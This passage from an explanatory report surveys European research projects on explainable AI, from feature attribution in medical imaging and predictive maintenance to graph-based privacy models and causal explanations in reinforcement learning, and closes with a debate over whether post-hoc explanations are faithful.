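Unlike ANTIDOTE, which concentrated on one kind of data, MUCCA chose several. Its researchers were concerned that many explanation methods worked well only when tailored to one application. They planned to try the same set of methods on particle physics, medical imaging, the diagnosis of airway and lung disease, and neuroscience, according to their project page, *A CHIST-ERA IV Explainable Machine Learning-based Artificial Intelligence (XAI), Call 2019*.

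For each application, the researchers planned to apply the best existing methods that suited it, look for their shortcomings, and then design new methods to address them. They expected trouble with raw data, which can contain a huge number of values and a lot of noise.

The crude attribution method from the loan example is slow on large inputs because it reruns the network once for each input. Three facts about an applicant needed three reruns. A medical image of 512 by 512 pixels needs 262,144, which would take more than four minutes at a thousandth of a second each. A scan made up of 200 such images would take over 14 hours. Changing one pixel will also rarely affect the output by more than the noise does.

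Researchers can instead group the pixels into blocks of 16 by 16, which cuts the work to 1,024 reruns per image, or about a second. But a tumour smaller than a block shares its score with the healthy tissue around it, so a doctor could not tell which the network had used.

Particle physics offers an unusually good way to check explanations. Physicists train many of their networks on simulated collisions, so they know which particles came from the process they are looking for and can see whether an explanation highlights them. In medical imaging, the nearest equivalent is a radiologist's outline of a tumour, and two radiologists may outline the same tumour differently.

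MUCCA ran from February 2021 to July 2025, about a year and a half longer than the usual maximum of three years. Its project page describes the three steps but gives no measurements of how well the new methods worked.

INFORM dealt only with medical images, specifically radiomics, which turns scans into large sets of measurements, such as the shape and texture of a tumour, and uses them to predict outcomes such as how the disease will develop. An explanation for a neural network in this field is often a coloured map over the scan. Comparing the map with a radiologist's outline can be a misleading test of the explanation. If the network has learned to recognise a label that one hospital prints on its scans, an accurate map will highlight the label and match the outline poorly. A better test is to blank out the highlighted area and check whether the prediction changes more than it does after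 blanking out a random area of the same size. Once the map has passed this test, comparing it with the radiologist's outline helps to judge the network.

### Explaining why a machine is about to fail

XPM worked on predictive maintenance, which uses sensor readings to forecast breakdowns so that technicians can act beforehand. Its members included Nowaczyk in Sweden, Grzegorz Nalepa at the Jagiellonian University in Poland and João Gama at the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC.

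In a hypothetical example, a neural network estimates an 80% chance that a train's air compressor will fail within a day. The explanation has to show how the inputs contributed to that estimate, and feature attribution assigns 50 points to the oil temperature and 10 to the motor current.

This shows the technician where to look but not what to repair. The oil could be hot because of a leak, a blocked cooler or a very warm day. It would be more useful to know that the temperature began to rise after the cooling fan slowed, and that earlier compressors with the same pattern had needed a new fan. An explanation like that requires knowledge of how the parts affect each other, in addition to the network's output.

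Researchers can test the explanations against maintenance records. Suppose the records cover 50 past failures, and the explanations pointed to the right part in 35. If the fan caused 30 of the 50 failures, always guessing the fan would have been nearly as accurate. Researchers should compare the explanations with that simple guess, and preferably also with an experienced technician's diagnosis from the same readings.

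Successful warnings make this harder because if a technician replaces the fan in time, nobody can be sure that it would have failed. Researchers can inspect the old part for wear or cause faults in a test machine. They can also give technicians the same alarms with and without explanations and compare how quickly they find the fault. Only this comparison measures whether the explanations help the technicians.

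### Faces and false claims

The XAIface team set out to measure explainability in face recognition as well as improve it. A typical system compares two photographs, scores how similar the faces are and declares a match if the score is high enough. Suppose a pair scores 0.72 and a match requires 0.60. If covering the eyes in one photograph lowers the score to 0.50 and covering the mouth lowers it to 0.70, the match depended on the eyes. The explanation has to cover both photographs, because the same eyes might have little effect in a comparison with someone else. A map of the regions that affected the score would be most useful to a border guard if it made false matches easier to spot. A test on people would need to include correct matches too, in case the map makes guards more suspicious of everyone.

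CIMPLE applied explainable AI to manipulated information online. A system that flags a post as misleading could highlight the words that most affected its decision, such as "miracle" and "cure". This might help an engineer notice that the system reacts to sensational language, but it gives readers little reason to disbelieve the claim, because a true report may use the same words. Readers need evidence about the claim itself, such as a trial in which the supposed cure did not work. Such an explanation is closer to ANTIDOTE's arguments than to feature attribution. Tests on readers should include true posts as well as false ones, because otherwise an explanation that made people doubt everything would look like a success.

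## Projects on explaining to different users and explaining particular kinds of model

Engineers and readers need different explanations from the same misinformation detector, and one person may want several to be satisfied. Developers have many explanation methods to choose from but often don't know which will suit their users. The iSee project collected examples of what had worked elsewhere so that developers could reuse them.

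### Reusing explanations that worked

iSee's platform uses case-based reasoning, in which a program finds old problems similar to a new one and adapts their solutions. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *iSee*, divided each case into three parts: a description of the AI system, its users and their questions; a strategy for answering those questions; and the users' ratings of the result. They took most cases from published research and added a few anonymised ones from companies.

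One company had a neural network that looked for fractures in X-rays, and it wanted explanations for clinicians and for managers who check compliance. The platform handles a request like this in five steps:

1. The developer describes the network, its users and the questions they are likely to ask.
2. The platform discards every stored case that involves a different type of data.
3. It compares each remaining case with the new one, feature by feature, and averages the scores.
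4. If the best match leaves some questions unanswered, the platform borrows answers from the next-best cases.
5. The developer edits the strategy, tries it on users through a chatbot and stores the rated result as a new case.

In a simplified example with three features, clinicians ask three kinds of question. Case A covers two of them (a score of 0.67), has the same task (1) and uses a similar model (0.8), so its average is 0.82. Case B covers all three questions (1) but has a less similar task (0.6) and model (0.5), so its average is 0.70. The platform recommends A and takes the answer to the third question from B. This average does not include users' ratings, so a case that users disliked could still rank first.

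A strategy can combine several methods. In one of the project's examples, a user who asks why the network gave its answer sees a Grad-CAM map, which highlights the parts of the image that mattered most. If the user wants to check this, the platform shows similar images. If the user then asks a "what" question, the platform shows the results of Integrated Gradients, another feature attribution method.

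Wijekoon and colleagues tested the platform with six developers, three from companies and three from universities. The developers took about 26 minutes on average to enter a system and produce a strategy, and all six needed prompting. Compared with a benchmark of 163 other products, their ratings of the platform were "good" for novelty and for how motivating it was, but below average for dependability, partly because they worried about security. The company developers spent most of their time on what users wanted, while the academics spent most of theirs on the model's settings.

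The team acknowledged that six people were too few for firm conclusions. The test was about making a strategy, and it did not show whether a clinician given the recommended explanations would catch more of the network's mistakes.

### When software agents explain

EXPECTATION was about software agents, which are programs that act for a person or organisation. Agents with different knowledge would extract rules from their models, share those rules and adapt their explanations to each recipient.

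For example, one agent has a neural network that recommends meals. The agent tests thousands of meals on the network and finds a short rule that mostly gives the same answers: recommend anything under 600 calories with at least 20 grams of protein. Another agent, from a clinic, has a second rule that this user should eat no more than 2 grams of salt per meal. A soup with 550 calories, 30 grams of protein and 3 grams of salt meets the first rule but has too much salt for the second. The user is told that the soup is too salty for her, while her dietitian is shown both rules and their limits.

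The first rule is an approximation. If it agrees with the network on 920 of 1,000 meals, it is wrong about the network's choice on the other 80, and the dietitian should know that. An evaluation would have to measure this agreement separately from whether the user chooses better meals, because a rule that matches the network very closely can still be useless to someone who doesn't count calories.

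SAI went further and had the agents learn together, an approach that *Towards Modelling and Verification of Social Explainable AI* (2023) contrasts with today's opaque, centralised systems. In SAI's design, everyone has a "Personal AI Valet" that processes their data with an explainable model suited to them, and the valets interact to build a shared model or make a collective decision. The designers also wanted measurable models of human behaviour to guide the algorithms. An experimental simulation tool is available for testing the approach.

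Explanation is harder when valets learn together. Suppose Ana's valet has learned that price matters a lot when she picks a restaurant, with a weight of 0.9, while Ben's has learned a weight of 0.1. After averaging their models, both valets use 0.5. Telling Ana that price is moderately important would describe the shared model correctly, but not her own habits. Showing her both her original weight and the average would let her work out Ben's weight (twice 0.5, minus 0.9). With a thousand people in the average, she could no longer do this, but she would also have little idea whose habits had shaped her recommendation.

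### Pictures as linked objects

The GraphNEx team wanted to build the explanation into the model. GraphNEx's *Objectives* proposes breaking a large neural network into small units, each with a precise task and an output that people can interpret, and linking them in a graph. The project applied this approach to genetics and to privacy in images.

In the privacy work, a graph neural network decides whether a photograph is private or public. The graph has a node for each of 80 kinds of object, such as a person or a car, and two more for "private" and "public". In one design, the weight of the link between an object and "private" is the share of private training images that contain the object. If people appear in 600 of 1,000 private images, the weight is 0.6. The nodes pass information along their links for several rounds, and the model chooses between the "private" and "public" nodes. It also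 scores each object from 0 to 1 for its relevance to "private" or "public", and the highest-scoring objects can serve as an explanation.

This is a reasonable explanation only if the graph helps to produce the answer. Xompero and Cavallaro (2025) tested this in *Learning Privacy from Visual Entities* by comparing two graph-based models, GIP and GPA, with simpler ones, including S2P, which has no graph. GPA was the project's own work, as GraphNEx's *Publications* page lists a 2022 paper on it that Cavallaro co-wrote.

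| Model | Main information used | Parameters trained |
|---|---|---|
| GIP | Image features of objects and the whole picture, with a graph | 514,600,884 |
| GPA | Number of each object and type of scene, with a graph | 14,175 |
| S2P | Type of scene only | 732 |

S2P performed about as well as the graph-based models on two collections, one of 34,562 images and one of 6,793. The graph had a negligible effect on performance, and most of the benefit came from adjusting the ordinary image-recognition networks that supplied its inputs. Xompero and Cavallaro used a single random seed, so small differences in performance mean little, but the models differ greatly in size.

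A list of objects from the graph could therefore look like a good explanation while having little to do with the model's success. S2P is easier to follow. An existing network scores the picture for 365 types of scene, and S2P multiplies each score by one weight for "private" and another for "public". With two constants, S2P has 732 parameters. The weights show whether "bedroom" pushes a picture towards "private", but not why the network gave the picture a high score for "bedroom".

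GraphNEx also tried explanations on people. In 2022, over 100 visitors to the Victoria and Albert Museum in London used a demonstration that described their own images in keywords and showed them how a company might exploit this information. At a computer vision conference in 2024, 19 people saw a later interface that shows the concepts a network finds in an image as a word cloud. GraphNEx's *Interfaces for Privacy Advisor and User Feedback* reports that 33.3% felt they better understood what an image could reveal, 53.3% were unsure and 13.3% saw no benefit. Those percentages fit 15 answers (five, eight and two) better than 19. Only four participants knew nothing about machine learning, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary social media users.

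### Why an agent chose an action

CausalXRL looked for causal explanations in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring more reward. A list of the inputs that mattered is often a poor explanation of an action, because the program may have chosen it for its effect many steps later. The University of Sheffield led the project from August 2021 to July 2024, with the University of Vienna and the French institute Inria as partners, according to the University of Vienna's *Causal eXplanations in Reinforcement Learning*.

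*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal and colleagues, 2020) had already used a causal model, a record of what affects what, to explain a program playing the strategy game StarCraft II. To answer "why A and not B?", the method follows the consequences of both actions through the model and reports where they differ. For instance, building a barracks leads to more soldiers, who can destroy more enemy buildings, while building another supply depot does not. In a study with 120 people, these explanations improved participants' satisfaction and their predictions of what the program would do next, compared with two other kinds of explanation. They did not significantly improve trust, according to the survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

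Madumal's team had to assume the direction of each causal link. In a paper from the project, *Dynamical-VAE-based Hindsight to Learn the Causal Dynamics of Factored-POMDPs*, Han, Basu and colleagues (2024) tried to learn the links from records of past behaviour, even when one of the variables was hidden.

Their main test used three numbers between 0 and 3, with the middle one hidden. At each step, the hidden number increases by the previous value of the first number, and the last number increases by the previous value of the hidden one, wrapping round so that 4 becomes 0. From 1, 2, 3, the numbers go to 1, 3, 1, then 1, 0, 0, then 1, 1, 0. If an action adds 1 to the first number during the first step, the sequence becomes 2, 3, 1, then 2, 1, 0, then 2, 3, 1. The last number differs only at the third step, and the effect reaches it through the hidden number, so an explanation based only on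 the visible numbers would miss the connection.

It helps to look at what happened next. If the last number went from 3 to 1 without an action, the hidden number must have been 2. But Han and colleagues also added noise, which changed a number by 1 in either direction 10% of the time, so it could have been 1 or 3. Their method combines an estimate from the past with later observations to settle this. The table shows how often each approach recovered the hidden number, averaged over three runs:

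| Information used | Noise in the hidden number | Noise in the visible numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Past and present | 86.5% | 97.1% |
| Present and next step | 100% | 86.6% |
| Present and all later steps | 100% | 91.4% |
| Past, present and later steps (new method) | 100% | 100% |

The new method also found the correct causal links in both settings, and in two larger examples with five numbers. This is a good result for a small artificial problem, but finding the links is only a step towards explaining an action, and nobody asked people whether the links helped them understand one. The project also helped fund *AdaStop* (2023), a statistical test that is useful for comparing reinforcement-learning programs in research but doesn't explain what they do.

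An unrelated method from Stony Brook University is also called CausalXRL (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026). It explains strategies in a simple war game by estimating how a change in one variable, such as a player's number of workers, affects another, such as the enemy's number of bases. Experts chose the variables, and participants in a small study found the explanations useful for inspecting strategies. The method assumes that the data contains every relevant variable, an assumption that Han and colleagues wanted to avoid.

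### Measuring explanations for different people

CHIST-ERA had asked for objective ways to evaluate explanations and for attention to which users need which explanations. iSee came closest to connecting the two. Users rate an explanation on its XEQ scale for learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement, and the platform stores the average for each. A hospital could use the scale to find out whether its clinicians were less satisfied with an explanation than its managers.

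The scale measures opinions, though, which are an unreliable guide to understanding. GraphNEx's conference questionnaire had the same weakness. Madumal's study, published before most of these projects started, tested understanding better by having people predict the program's behaviour.

At a workshop in 2022, GraphNEx researchers agreed on some criteria that depend less on opinion. Explanations should be simple, stable, robust to missing data, and appropriate to the field and the user. Stability is easy to test by removing 5% of the data, retraining the model and checking whether its three main reasons change. Suitability for a user is harder to test because it depends on the user's task, and an explanation that helps one group might slow down another. For example, clinicians could look for wrong diagnoses among 40 X-rays, with and without the explanation, while managers look for a hospital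 where the network makes twice as many errors.

The projects produced a reusable questionnaire and a sensible list of criteria, but their user tests fell well short of the objective benchmarks in the call. The tests measured how developers and conference visitors felt about a tool, and the samples were tiny.

### Does the field need a new paradigm?

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) made an earlier complaint about evaluation. It argued that most researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and surveyed over 250 social science publications that could help them do better. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, think the problem is too deep for that kind of reform to fix. They object to post-hoc explanation of complex models when its main aim is to win users' trust. They accept that the same tools can help with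 debugging, and they do not object to models that people can understand from the start.

Their central argument concerns post-hoc explanations, which often come from a second, simpler model, such as the meal rule above. If the second model works in the same way as the first, the first was already understandable and needed no separate explanation. If it works differently, the explanation is unfaithful or, at best, of unknown faithfulness. They also cite a review of 34 systems from 2019–2021, in which most explanations were shallow and few systems let users interact with and adapt them, although this helped understanding the most.

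They would rather have experts verify and certify what a model does. Radiologists would check the fracture network against thousands of X-rays with known outcomes, and a hospital would rely on the network because of its record. Researchers would also study models' internal workings for technical purposes, without presenting the results as explanations of the world, and would design systems around particular groups of users.

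GraphNEx's results give the critics some support, since its graph looked meaningful but hardly affected performance. They also complicate the critics' argument, because the graph was part of the model and not a post-hoc addition, so even a built-in explanation can be wrong. Xompero and Cavallaro found the problem by testing the parts separately, and any explanation needs that kind of test.

The best reply to the dilemma is that an explanation doesn't have to describe the whole model. The bank in the earlier loan example can tell an applicant that her estimated risk would have been 30% instead of 70% if she had missed no payments. This is exactly true of the network, and the bank can confirm it by running the network again. The explanation needs no second model, though it leaves most of the network unexplained. Certifying that the network is right 95% of the time is no substitute, because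 that doesn't help her spot a payment that the bank recorded wrongly. The explanation doesn't prove that missed payments cause defaults, and the bank shouldn't suggest that it does.

Explanations can also be useful without winning trust, as in the StarCraft study. The critics are right that an explanation should not be a reason to rely on an untested model, but their case for giving up on explaining individual decisions is much weaker.

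Afroogh and colleagues include large language models in their criticism, but the projects offer little evidence for or against that part of it. iSee's worked example was an X-ray classifier, GraphNEx's privacy comparison used image networks, and Han and colleagues used a simulation with at most five variables. ANTIDOTE tested language models on tasks such as answering exam questions and labelling arguments, but those tests did not try to explain how the models reached their answers.

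Some of the methods would be hard to transfer to language models. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients need access to a model's internal calculations, which developers usually don't have when they use a language model through a company's interface. iSee's platform can warn about this. A list of 80 objects also has no obvious equivalent for a long conversation. A language model can explain its own answer, but even a fluent explanation may have little to do with how the model produced the answer, just as GraphNEx's graph had little to do with performance.
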